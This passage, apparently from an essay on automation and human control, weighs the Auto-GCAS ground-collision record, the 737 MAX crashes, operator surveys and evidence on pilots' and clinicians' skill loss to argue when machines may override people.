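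The Air Force also announces rescues but rarely publishes the number of unnecessary activations. A better measure would be the rate of ground collisions per flying hour in aircraft with and without the system, before and after 2014. Such collisions were a large problem before the system was introduced. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to them.

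Even with a generous allowance for doubtful cases, the Auto-GCAS record supports the exception. The unconscious pilots in particular had no other way to survive. But the record covers only one simple decision, pulling up from the ground, which is almost always right. The computer holds the manoeuvre for only a few seconds, and the pilot can stop it. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the automation kept pushing the nose down, show what can happen without those conditions. Auto-GCAS is therefore not a precedent for applying the exception to decisions with several plausible answers.

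### What operators say

Operators' opinions matter because people can ignore or switch off automation they dislike. In *Tipping point* (2012), Marek Bekier and colleagues surveyed air traffic controllers and found that controllers accepted automated help up to the point where the decision passed from them to the machine, and then largely rejected it. This limit is close to the one Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for risky decisions.

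The agreement is weaker support than it seems. Controllers who object to losing decisions to automation may be judging the danger or protecting the most interesting part of their job, and their answers don't show which. Those who have never used the tool also have to imagine it.

In a survey of US health workers published in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, Scientific American reported. The survey measured concern rather than skill loss, and when it appeared, the only direct clinical evidence of such loss was the disputed study from Poland.

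People are also poor judges of whether they have kept a skill. Seven of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the three instrument failures no better than the other nine.
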